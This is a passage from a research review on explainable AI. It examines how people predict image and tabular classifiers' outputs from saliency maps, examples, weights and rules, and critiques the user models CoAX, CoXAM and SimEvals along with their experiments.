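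The researchers recruited 240 people to make the drawings and excluded 103, mostly from the group that outlined the true label, because their outlines differed too much from the average. They did this to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it also removes anyone who sincerely saw the photograph differently. Their registered threshold was stricter and would have excluded 82% of the true-label group. The correlation was 0.86 with either threshold.

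The instructions also differed between the two groups. People given the true label only had to enclose the object, while those given the other label had to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to". The second set of drawings therefore shows people's guesses about a machine, whereas the theory requires the explanations they would give on their own behalf.

An average drawing may not represent any particular user well, either. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the eye movements of 62 people while they explained how they had classified photographs. Some concentrated on the main object and gave more conceptual explanations, while others looked around more widely and described what they saw. The AI saliency maps were most similar to the second group's gaze. If the theory is right,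 the same map could persuade one kind of user and not the other, and a model built on the average drawing would not predict the difference.

A trained model might eventually replace the people who draw the saliency maps. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on human saliency maps and report in *HSI* that it can predict them successfully. The theory also needs maps for wrong labels, such as a map of the region that would justify calling a toaster a quill. These are probably harder to predict because people have no obvious object to point to.

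*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) gives some informal support for the idea that people judge a saliency map against the one they would have made. It describes an "explanation confirmation bias" in saliency maps for text, where people approve of a map that highlights the words they would have highlighted. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves while choosing maps for their study. But approving of a map is different from using it to infer the AI's answer, and only evidence of the second would support the formula.

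### Belief projection or confidence in AI?

The 73% figure may have arisen because people expected ResNet-50 to classify the photographs as they did, or because they thought image classifiers are usually right. Most of the photographs were easy for people, so both beliefs lead to the same guess. The second explanation is plausible because *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI systems perform compared with themselves.

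The barn experiment offers some evidence for projection. Seven raters had judged how familiar each pair of categories was. The more familiar the pair, the more often participants assumed that ResNet-50 had answered correctly, so their accuracy rose with familiarity when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. General confidence in AI would produce this link only if people also assumed that the AI finds the same things easy as they do, which is a kind of projection. Saliency maps weakened the link whether ResNet-50 was right or wrong.

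Better evidence comes from questions that have no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave people economic choices, such as whether to take a safe reward or a risky one. The participants chose for themselves and then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Predictions also varied with participants' own preferences, so someone who liked risk expected GPT-4o to take more of it.

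He and colleagues separate these two tendencies in a simple model:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (GPT-4o's choice − average human choice)

A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. A higher ρ means people project their own preferences onto the AI, and a lower *r* means they expect it to behave like people in general. The data ruled out both ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. People projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o about as strongly as onto other people, and experience with generative AI made no clear difference.

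The saliency-map model cannot make this distinction because its prior is a group average. People in the control group guessed ResNet-50's labels for the photographs but did not give their own. If they had given both, the researchers could have tested whether people who disagreed about a photograph also disagreed about how the AI would label it.

### Choosing explanations for a modelled user

The formula takes a finished explanation and predicts its effect. Bayesian Teaching, the method behind the maps and examples in the barn experiment, works in the other direction. It searches for an explanation that would lead a modelled user to the right belief about the AI. The "right" belief is whatever the AI answered, so for the barn photograph the method looks for examples that would lead someone to expect "flagpole". It works as follows:

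1. Draw two barn photographs and two flagpole photographs at random from the AI's training data.
2. Let the modelled user learn the two categories from these four examples alone.
3. Record the probability that it then gives to "flagpole" for the barn photograph.
4. Repeat with other sets of examples, and show people a set for which this probability is above 0.8.

The saliency maps apply the same logic to pixels instead of photographs. The method applies 1,000 random masks to the image, each of which hides some areas. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave ResNet-50 confident of the label. If an image contains seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them is enough for the label "goldfish", but the average map marks all seven. The calculation is identical to RISE, an existing method for producing saliency maps, so Bayesian Teaching gives a new justification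 for these maps without changing them.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with 631 people. Each person took part in one of 15 versions of the experiment and guessed ResNet-50's labels for 150 photographs. Some versions used examples that the method rated as helpful. Others used examples whose ratings ran evenly from very poor to very good, so the researchers could check the ratings against people's guesses.

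Better-rated examples led to more correct guesses when ResNet-50 had been right (regression coefficient 0.77), but the ratings had no detectable relation to people's accuracy when it had been wrong (−0.01). The method therefore predicted the effect of examples only in the cases where people needed little help.

A likely reason is the choice of modelled user. It was a version of ResNet-50 with a new final layer, so it shared most of the network that had made the mistakes. Examples that led it to label an image a flagpole might not sway a person who plainly sees a barn. The 2022 theory was partly a response to this problem. In it, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier modelled user correlated only weakly with people and left out belief projection, even though they had argued that people project their beliefs. Later researchers who optimised explanations against a learned simulator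 faced a similar question about whether the simulator resembled a person.

### Later tests

Two follow-ups applied Bayesian Teaching to new images. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, used photographs that people find easy but ResNet-50 confidently mislabels. The same 89 photographs later served for the test of the theory. They showed 160 people maps, examples, both or neither. Their fitted regression implies roughly these rates of correct guesses:

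| Explanation | AI wrong (adversarial photographs) | AI right (ordinary photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Examples | 35% | 88% |
| Map | 49% | 95% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

The barn experiment suggested that maps help people spot the AI's mistakes and examples help them recognise its correct answers. These results support only the first claim. Maps again helped most when the AI was wrong, but examples lowered accuracy when it was right, even though the method had selected them as helpful. Adding examples to a map also brought no benefit. In the barn experiment, examples selected as helpful had done better than random ones, but examples in general had made no significant difference compared with none.

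The second follow-up, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), applied the method to chest X-rays. Seven radiology residents and a medical student predicted an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. After seeing four example X-rays and a saliency map of the X-ray in question, they were correct in an average of six cases out of eight. The study had no group without explanations, so this result doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The map also nearly gave away the answer, because it showed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the AI based its diagnosis on those probabilities. Someone who saw a large bright area could have predicted "pneumothorax" without learning anything from the examples.

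A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that saliency maps had inconsistent effects in image classification. They helped people in one experiment, but in another they helped or harmed depending on whether the AI was right. The way a map is displayed could matter too. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) notes that most studies keep the display fixed. The 2022 formula also ignores the display and uses only the numbers behind the map. In the barn experiment, at least, it made no significant difference whether a map coloured the important regions or blurred the unimportant ones.

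In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested saliency maps on object detection, where an AI has to find every vehicle in a street scene. They had 68 people predict which vehicles the AI would detect and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. Everyone then studied the AI's results on training images, but only half the participants saw saliency maps with them. Afterwards, both groups made predictions about new images. Both got better at predicting the AI's false alarms, and the maps made no detectable difference.

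The researchers' explanation fits the theory quite well. People were already looking at the regions that mattered to the AI, so the maps showed them little they did not expect. A map can correct a user's belief only if it differs from the one the user would have drawn for the answer they had in mind. But the experiment did not test the formula directly, because participants made their predictions without a map and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

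After training, participants no longer assumed the AI would perform as they did, but their estimates of its overall performance were no more accurate than before. They still could not tell which vehicles it would miss, with or without saliency maps. The maps are poorly suited to teaching this because they typically highlight nothing for an object the AI has failed to detect.

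## Can a model of memory and reasoning predict how people misread explanations?

The saliency-map model assumes that every user makes the same comparison. People who see a table of scores can read it in several ways, and some of those ways don't work. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, published two user models in 2026 that simulate these ways of reading step by step. CoAX covers users who see feature importance, feature attribution or no explanation. CoXAM covers users who see weights, rules or a mixture of the two. The researchers built both in the same way:

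1. They asked students to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, and sorted what the students said into reasoning strategies.
2. They wrote a program for each strategy.
3. They collected predictions from several hundred people online and searched for the strategy and settings that best reproduced each person's answers.

An earlier attempt started from theory. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) combined learning by gradually adjusting a mental model after feedback with learning by deliberately testing hypotheses. The Singapore models have traces of both kinds of learning, but their strategies come from users' descriptions of what they were doing.

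### Four ways to read the same scores

For CoAX, 20 undergraduates predicted how an AI had classified cases such as wines. The labels were neutral ("type 1" and "type 2"), so knowing about wine was little help. The students used four strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Picks a few features that seem to matter in general and recalls cases with similar values |
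| Salient features | Picks the features with the highest scores in this case and recalls cases with similar values |
| Attribution sum | Works out which label each feature favours and adds up the scores |
| Importance categorisation | Ignores the values and recalls cases with similar scores |

The last of these is a mistake because it treats importance scores as facts about the wine. The first doesn't use the explanation. One student fell back on that approach after finding that predictions based on the importance scores were "sometimes" wrong.

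Students who saw importance scores split between the strategies, but everyone who saw signed attributions added them up. This result fits poorly with the position paper *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which argues that people prefer to reason by similarity and that typical examples therefore suit them better than weights. The students did compare cases when they had to work out what a score meant, but they switched to adding when the display gave them values to add.

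Even people who use the better strategy can misunderstand the explanation. Importance scores leave out the evidence against the AI's answer, so every feature with a score above zero favours the same label, and a user who knows which label one of these features favours can work out the answer. One student misread the scores by weighing the sulphates, which seemed to favour one label, against the other features, which seemed to favour the other.

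### How CoAX recalls past cases

CoAX is based on instance-based learning. In the usual version, described in *SpeedyIBL* (2021), each remembered case has an activation that depends on how similar it is to the current situation, how recently and often it has come up, and some noise. A person is more likely to recall a case with higher activation. These memory rules come from ACT-R, which *AIBL* (2026) describes as an influential model of human long-term memory.

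CoAX uses a simpler version:

activation = −λ × ln(age)

similarity = exp(−α × distance + activation)

probability of a label = (total similarity of recalled cases with that label) / (total similarity of all recalled cases)

Age is the time since the user saw the case, and distance measures how much its feature values differ from those of the new case. The decay rate λ is 0.5 for everyone, a figure from earlier memory research. The distance sensitivity α and the retrieval threshold vary from person to person. The simulated user forgets any case whose activation is below the threshold.

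Suppose a user with α = 5 remembers two cases:

| Label of the past case | Age | Distance | Activation | Similarity | Probability of this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The older case is so much closer that the user strongly favours label 2. But if the retrieval threshold rises above −0.69, the user forgets that case and is certain to answer "label 1". Such a user would be unusually forgetful. Bin Rawshan and colleagues searched only thresholds from −2.8 to −1.5. A case is forgotten at an age of about 270 at the lowest of these thresholds and about 20 at the highest. They don't specify whether those ages are in trials or seconds.

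Three of the strategies use these formulas but calculate the distance from different inputs. A sensitive-features user compares the few features that best separate the two labels in memory. A salient-features user compares the features with the highest scores in the present case. An importance-categorisation user compares the scores instead of the feature values. For example, the AI might rate one wine highly because its alcohol is high and another poorly because its alcohol is low. If alcohol scores 3 in both cases and no other feature counts, the distance between the two wines is zero, and the simulated user can't tell them apart.

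Attribution sum works by addition:

probability of label 1 = σ(ζ × Σ(importance × direction))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, ζ sets how strongly the user responds to the total, and each direction is +1 or −1. Signed attributions show the directions on screen, but without them the user has to infer the directions from remembered cases. If alcohol scores 3 and sulphates score 1, both in favour of label 1, then with ζ = 1 the probability of answering "label 1" is 0.98. If the user remembers alcohol's direction backwards, the total becomes −2 and the probability falls to 0.12.

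CoAX also includes a fifth option, random guessing, for people who weren't trying.

### What 335 people did

Each of the 335 participants worked with one dataset (wine quality, people's incomes or types of forest) and saw either one kind of explanation or none. In each of two sessions, they practised on 10 cases with feedback. They then predicted the AI's output for 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it.

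The published averages make it possible to compare CoAX's predictions with people's results in terms of effectiveness. The figures below are gains in accuracy, in percentage points, over the group that never saw an explanation:

| Explanation on screen | Dataset | People | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Income | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Attribution | Forest | 36.7 | 40.6 |
| Attribution | Wine | 22.5 | 16.1 |
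| Importance | Income | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| Importance | Forest | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Importance | Wine | 4.1 | 1.0 |

CoAX correctly predicts that attributions help much more than importance scores, but this is easy to predict because attributions are signed scores that usually add up to the AI's answer. The gain from importance scores is harder to predict. CoAX is right that it is largest on the income data, but its errors of three to five points are about as large as the gains on the other two datasets. The human figures are also imprecise, because the researchers assigned only about one participant in seven, or roughly 16 people per dataset, to the group without explanations.

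Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report that practising with explanations helped people after the explanations were removed. Their detailed tables show a significant benefit in only one of the six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine data. On the forest data, people who had practised with attributions were slightly less accurate than people who had never seen any.

To infer how each person had reasoned, the researchers ran the strategies against that person's answers and kept the best match. With importance scores on screen, the shares varied by dataset:

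- attribution sum: 37–39%
- sensitive features: 22–35%
- salient features: 18–37%
- importance categorisation: 3–7%.

Ignoring the explanation was several times more common than treating scores as values. When people who had practised with attributions no longer had them, between 32% and 65% kept adding up remembered scores, and the rest relied on a few sensitive features. Random guessing was the best fit for 14.2% of participants.

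So few people made the scores-as-values mistake that it is hard to measure how much it reduces accuracy. Across the datasets, the researchers rank it third of the four strategies for accuracy, ahead only of ignoring the explanation. The wine dataset was the only one where their test could distinguish the people who made the mistake from those who added up importance scores.

### Did CoAX predict these answers or describe them?

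Simulated and human accuracy on the income data correlated at 0.952 across 11 combinations of explanation, test and strategy. When the researchers matched the mix of simulated users to the proportions of strategies they had inferred, the group averages correlated at 0.988.

The researchers had fitted CoAX to the same sessions, so neither figure measures how well it forecasts. They chose each person's strategy and settings to match that person's 18 test answers, then drew simulated users from the resulting distribution. Sorting people by strategy also makes agreement more likely, because someone who answers accurately will tend to match an accurate strategy, whatever they were really thinking. Human and simulated accuracy would therefore agree to some extent even if many of the strategy labels were wrong. Using the same distribution of settings for all three datasets was a partial safeguard.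 A proper forecast would use a person's first session to predict the second, or two datasets to predict the third.

The researchers also compared CoAX with three ordinary machine learners: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a neural network. These learned from the 10 practice cases, and the researchers adjusted their settings to each person's answers. One measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the answers people actually gave. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each adjustable parameter, because a flexible model can fit noise:

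BIC = 2 × answers × (negative log-likelihood per answer) + parameters × ln(answers)

| Explanation | CoAX: negative log-likelihood | Best rival: negative log-likelihood | CoAX: BIC | Best rival: BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX always has a better likelihood than the neural network. With attributions, however, its BIC is worse than the network's 21.3, even though the researchers' table marks CoAX's figure as the best. This result depends on how they counted parameters. Their figures imply a penalty for about five parameters in CoAX and two in the network, but attribution sum, the only strategy that people used in this condition, has three. With a penalty for three, CoAX's BIC would be about 19.8, which is better than the network's.

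A larger problem is that all three of CoAX's average BICs are higher than the BIC for random guessing. A coin toss has no parameters, so its BIC for 18 answers is 2 × 18 × ln 2, or 25.0. Random guessing was one of the options, and the researchers say they kept the option with the lowest BIC, so the averages should not be above 25.0 unless they penalised random guessing for parameters it doesn't have. The fitted settings are also inconsistent. Thresholds between −2.8 and −1.5 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.65, but the reported standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5. The simulated users depend on these settings, so the discrepancy could affect the simulation results as well.

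It is also unclear how reliably 18 yes-or-no answers can identify a strategy. If two strategies agree on four cases out of five, only three or four of the answers can tell them apart. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise modellers to generate artificial data from their models before relying on them. For example, *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* simulated 120 people with each of two models, fitted both models to all the simulated answers, and identified the right model for 104 of the 120 people in one case and 101 in the other. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no such check for CoAX or CoXAM, so the estimated shares of each strategy could be quite inaccurate.

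### Rules or weights?

The dispute over rules and weights is older than explainable AI. Psychologists studying judgement found that adding up a few cues works well, even when every cue has the same weight. Others found that short, explicit rules can do about as well as statistical formulas when time or information is limited. Experiments on AI explanations have had equally mixed results. In one study, users made more precise predictions with less effort when they saw if–then rules produced by a method called Anchors, but Hase and Bansal found that LIME's weights helped more. In a large comparison, decision trees worked better than weights.

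Users also disagree about rules. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that the rules were hard to understand and that they gave no reasoning.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 24 students to see why results differ, and built CoXAM from the seven strategies they found. Three are for forward simulation. With weights, some students estimated the result by multiplying the largest weights by the feature values and adding the products. Others relied on a general sense of which features pushed the result which way. With rules, students followed the decision tree from the top.

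CoXAM stores what the user has learned in chunks, which are small records such as "alcohol: weight 2". It uses a fuller memory formula than CoAX:

activation = ln(Σ age^−0.5) − mismatches + noise

The sum covers every past use of the chunk, so repetition strengthens a memory. A chunk used once, 4 time units ago, has an activation of −0.69 before noise. If the user also used it 1 unit ago, its activation rises to 0.41. Mismatches are differences between the chunk and what the user is trying to recall, and including them allows for mix-ups between similar chunks.

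A rule takes several chunks to remember, compared with one for a weight. To follow a two-level tree from memory, the simulated user must recall a feature, a threshold and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If each of the seven recalls succeeded 95% of the time (an invented figure), the user would reach the right label about 70% of the time. A user who forgets one weight can still add up the others.

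### Accuracy against time

Once the user has some evidence, CoXAM uses a drift-diffusion model to turn it into an answer. In this standard account of choices between two options, evidence builds up noisily towards one answer or the other until it reaches a boundary. A more careful person sets the boundary further away:

probability of the favoured answer = σ(2 × effort × evidence / noise²)

expected time = (effort / evidence) × tanh(effort × evidence / noise²)

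For weights, the strength of the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. Contributions of +3, +1 and −2 total 2, and their sizes add up to 6, so the strength is 0.33. With noise of 1 and effort of 1, the user gives the favoured answer 66% of the time. Doubling the effort raises this to 79%, but the user takes 3.6 times as long to answer.

CoXAM then has to choose a strategy and an amount of effort. It does so by computational rationality, which *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) describes as treating decisions as optimal within the limits of a person's time, memory and mental effort. In CoXAM, each strategy has a value:

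value = probability of success − γ × expected time

The parameter γ sets how much accuracy a simulated user would give up to save one second. CoXAM calculates the time a user takes by adding one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation to the time given by the drift-diffusion model. On the wine data with the explanation on screen, simulated users who followed the tree were right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds, while those who used a general sense of the weights were right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds. The second strategy gains 3.4 percentage points for 2.5 extra seconds, so it is worth using only if the user would give up less than about 1.4 points of accuracy to save a second. CoXAM uses this trade-off to explain why users who saw both formats would mostly rely on the rules, even where the weights led to slightly better predictions.

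A small neural network makes the choice, after learning by trial and error on four other datasets. *More Than Irrational* (2025) reports that few models in this tradition have dealt with limited memory in a general way, so CoXAM is unusual in combining limited memory with a learned choice. However, CoXAM doesn't cover everything that makes a calculation hard. It allows two seconds for every calculation, whatever the size of the numbers, yet Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rough arithmetic did better on the mushroom data than on the wine data because the numbers were smaller.

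### When each format helped

The CoXAM study tested all 340 participants both with the explanation on screen and from memory. In forward simulation, weights and rules each had an advantage in only one of these tests. On the wine data, people who had learned weights were more accurate from memory than people who had learned rules (72.3% against 63.9%). On the mushroom data, people were more accurate with rules than with weights when the explanation was on screen (78.7% against 65.6%), but accuracy with rules fell to 63.9% from memory.

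For weights, having the explanation on screen made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people had learned the weights. But the result would be the same if people had ignored the weights throughout, and the study can't rule this out because every group saw some kind of explanation.

The counterfactual task was harder. Participants could change only one feature and had to move it as little as possible. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for forward simulation, where guessing gives 50%, but participants did have more to work out because they had to choose which feature to change and by how much. They also received no feedback in this part of the study.

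Many users seem to have avoided working through the rules. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the counterfactual answers given with rules to a shortcut in which users repeat a change they made earlier. For simulated users shown an explanation of the wine data, this shortcut worked only 20.9% of the time.

The explanations also caused part of the difficulty. Their weights and rules came from simple models that imitated the AI and agreed with it on 90% of the test cases, but the smallest change that alters a simple model's answer may not alter the AI's. When simulated users crossed a threshold in the displayed tree for wine, they changed the tree's prediction 61.3% of the time but the AI's only 33.2% of the time. Even someone who read the tree perfectly could therefore fail to change the AI's prediction in nearly half of the cases where they changed the tree's.

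Participants in *AtomEx* (2026) had the same problem with photographs. They studied a card listing how many points various visible parts of an image added to a score, then predicted an image classifier's answers. Their predictions matched the classifier's answers on 60.4% of photographs overall, but on only 30.0% of those where the card's scores gave a different answer, because they followed the card. To predict such errors, a user model has to account for where the explanation is unfaithful as well as how people read it.

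### How well does CoXAM fit?

Across 12 conditions, CoXAM's accuracy in forward simulation correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. As with CoAX, the researchers had fitted the model to the same people they compared it with.

Wilson and Collins warn against comparing a favoured model with "strawmen". In forward simulation, CoXAM had a better BIC than all but one of its rivals, but most of those rivals were very weak. A coin toss would have a BIC of 55.5 for 40 answers. CoXAM's BICs were all lower, and so better, at 48.8 to 54.1. Of the 14 rival BICs, 12 were worse than a coin toss and one was level with it. The only strong rival was the displayed decision tree itself, with an allowance for random errors. On mushrooms, it predicted answers better than CoXAM did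 for people who had seen rules (47.1 against 52.5), so much of what those people did was follow the tree with occasional errors.

The counterfactual comparison is less secure. CoXAM's main rival assumes that people choose features in proportion to their overall importance to the AI, and it has no fitted parameters. The researchers fitted three parameters for CoXAM, but its published BICs for this task include no penalty for them. With a penalty for all three, CoXAM would score worse than this rival in four of the six conditions. One of the three affects how far users move a feature rather than which feature they choose. With a penalty for only the other two, CoXAM would score slightly better than the rival in all six.

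The fit may be poorer because CoXAM's strategy chooser tracks how often each strategy has succeeded, which participants in the counterfactual task could not know.

### Experiments on simulated users

A fitted model lets researchers simulate studies that would be expensive to run with people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate 100 users per condition, varying practice cases from 1 to 13 and features from 1 to 9. Without an explanation on screen, accuracy rose with practice up to a point and fell as features were added. With signed attributions on screen, accuracy was high after a single practice case and rose with more features.

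The researchers present these results as hypotheses and have not tested them with people. Some follow directly from the model's assumptions. For example, practice can't help a simulated user who adds up the scores on the screen, because that user has nothing to learn from it. The simulations also assume that people shown nine features would use the same strategies, in the same proportions, as people shown five, but real users might give up on a display with nine bars.

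*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to predict which properties of an explanation would matter for each task, and then ran a study with people. The simulations suggested that faithfulness would matter for forward simulation and for detecting the use of a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. For counterfactual simulation, they suggested that robustness would matter, which broadly means that similar cases get similar explanations. They also suggested that the value of a short explanation would depend on how much effort a user could spend. The human results agreed with all of these predictions. Predicting which property matters is less demanding than predicting accuracy, as CoAX does, but these predictions were made before the human data were collected.

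Nofshin and colleagues' simulated users predicted top performers' decisions best. The Singapore models may also fit capable users better. Before the main studies, the researchers gave people a short comprehension test on the display. They excluded those who failed, who numbered 165 for CoAX, a third of the total, and 300 for CoXAM, nearly half. Such screening is common and removes people who aren't paying attention, but it also removes those most likely to misread an explanation, whom a designer may most need to know about.

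Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The strategies come from university students, and the people who tested them were online workers. The tasks had two possible outputs and five or six features. Neither model accounts for how a chart looks, and neither predicts trust or satisfaction. The researchers warn that developers who tune explanations to score well with simulated users could neglect trust and satisfaction. They also advise developers to interview the people who will use an explanation instead of inventing strategies for them, since experts may not think as users do.

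To handle explanations in ordinary language, the user model would need another component to turn text into features and rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, but not to replace the whole user model, because its reasoning would be hard to trace. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to simulating people who use desktop software. Language models drive the simulated user, but its perception, memory and intentions are separate parts that a researcher can edit. In six demonstrations, the team changed one part and traced how the simulated user's behaviour changed.

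For now, the researchers recommend using their models to find likely misreadings early. They say any firm claim still requires studies with real users, including any claim that a remedy such as a tutorial works.

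## Can a machine learner take the place of human participants?

Building a user model such as CoAX takes interviews, a program for every strategy and several hundred participants. A stand-in needs no theory of how people reason. The difference between its scores with and without an explanation serves as an estimate of the explanation's effectiveness. Researchers use three kinds of stand-in, and each supports a different conclusion:

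- A trained learner starts out knowing nothing about the task and learns it from explanations and correct answers. It shows whether the explanations contain the information that the task requires.
- A prompted language model reads the same instructions as a participant and answers in a participant's place. It shows how people would respond only if explanations change its answers as they change people's.
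- A decision simulator learns from recorded human answers to predict what people will answer. It shows how people would respond as long as the new users and explanations resemble the recorded ones.

### Explanations as lessons

An early automatic test treated an explanation as a lesson. In the set-up of Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a teacher classifies texts and a student model learns to predict the teacher's outputs. One student sees only texts and outputs. Another also sees which words the explanation marks. Both then predict outputs for new texts, with no explanations:

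value of the explanations = accuracy of the student taught with them − accuracy of the student taught without them

Withholding the explanations at the end, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, stops them from giving away the answer. Suppose an explanation marked the first word of every text that the teacher called negative and the second word of every text it called positive. A student who could see the marks would always be right without learning anything about the teacher. Explanations could also give students an unfair advantage by including all the teacher's internal numbers, so Pruthi and colleagues allowed only formats that people can read and used students built differently from the teacher.

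In one of their tests, the teachers were people who had labelled film reviews and marked the passages that supported each label. A student model trained on 600 reviews without the marks reached 75.5%. It reached 81.5% when the researchers trained its attention (the weights that set how much each word counts) to focus on the marked passages, but only 75.2% when they instead trained it to predict those passages as a second task. The benefit of the explanations therefore depended on how the student used them.

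When the teacher was a machine, the most useful of seven attribution methods were integrated gradients and one based on attention. LIME was among the least useful. It had helped Hase and Bansal's participants with tabular data, whereas the student models were given text, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) turned the test into a training method that adjusts the explanations until the student predicts the teacher better.

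### SimEvals

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built a more general tool, SimEvals, for researchers deciding which explanations to include in a human study. It has three steps:

1. The researcher chooses a task and turns each question into a record. The record holds everything a participant would see, such as the input and its explanation, along with the correct answer.
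2. For each kind of explanation, a separate learner trains on some of the records.
3. Each learner answers new records, with the explanations still available. The researcher takes forward the explanations whose learners score clearly higher.

Chen and colleagues applied SimEvals to three tasks. The first was forward simulation. In the second, which they call counterfactual reasoning, the learner had to predict whether the AI's output would rise if a given feature increased. In the third, it had to detect whether the AI had been trained on faulty data. The researchers created the fault by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38. Because the fault affects the whole AI, the learner judged a set of cases together.

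For forward simulation, the researchers compared the learners with Hase and Bansal's participants. For the other tasks, they recruited 20 people for each kind of explanation. The GAM in the table below is a model simple enough to show directly how each feature contributes to its output. The learners' figures are for the largest amount of data tested.

| Task | Explanation | Learner's accuracy | People's accuracy |
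|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of raising a feature | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of raising a feature | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detecting faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
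| Detecting faulty data | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Detecting faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Detecting faulty data | None (AI's predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The learners identified the explanations that helped people most, and these differed between tasks. LIME's linear formula indicates how the prediction changes when a feature rises, whereas a SHAP score describes how much the feature's present value contributed. Chen and colleagues also used SimEvals to decide how many cases to show people. The learner detected the faulty data 63.2% of the time when given SHAP scores for a single case and 99.8% of the time when given them for a set of 100, so they showed people scatter plots of 1,000 cases.

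The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learners saw the explanations during the test and may simply have read the output from them, which Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't do.

### Information that is there and information that people use

Chen and colleagues say that SimEvals measures only the predictive information in an explanation. If a learner detects faulty data every time, the explanation contains the evidence, but a person may still miss it. People given the same SHAP scores were right only about two-thirds of the time. The method is therefore better at ruling explanations out than at showing that they help people. If a learner with plenty of practice can't do the task from an explanation, a person probably can't either, unless that person has knowledge the learner lacks.

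Trained learners are also poor at predicting when an explanation will make people less accurate. A learner can ignore an explanation it finds useless, so its accuracy should fall little, if at all, whereas people may adopt a wrong rule. With SHAP, people judged the effect of raising a feature correctly 41.4% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely below the 50% expected by chance. They may have assumed that a positive score means a higher value would raise the output. People with no explanation scored 48.6%. The difference wasn't significant, but the learner's score of 64.9% gave no indication of a drop. In the CoAX study, even learners tuned to individual people gave lower probabilities to those people's actual answers than CoAX did.

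Language models have since acted as both explainer and learner. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026), one language-model agent explains in words what drives an outcome, such as customers leaving a company. A second agent predicts the outcome from the explanation, and a third revises the first agent's instructions until the errors stop falling. This improved predictions of customer losses, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the relationships in the data, whether or not the AI used them. A high score is therefore little evidence of whether a person could predict the AI's mistakes.

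### Language models as participants

A prompted language model might resemble a human participant more closely because it reads the same sentences and has some of the same background knowledge. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study of an app that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. The app gave either causal explanations or counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different result. The models rated the explanations' helpfulness, predicted the app's output for new cases and stated their confidence. The results reproduced most of the original conclusions but varied with the model and whether it could see its earlier answers.

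*ConSim* (2025) relied on this replication when it used language models in place of users to test concept-based explanations. It presents the models as a way to run large preliminary experiments, after which researchers would still need to test people.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with the results of five human studies. They asked only whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people. Their argument for this lower standard starts from a simple equation:

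model's average score = people's average score + error

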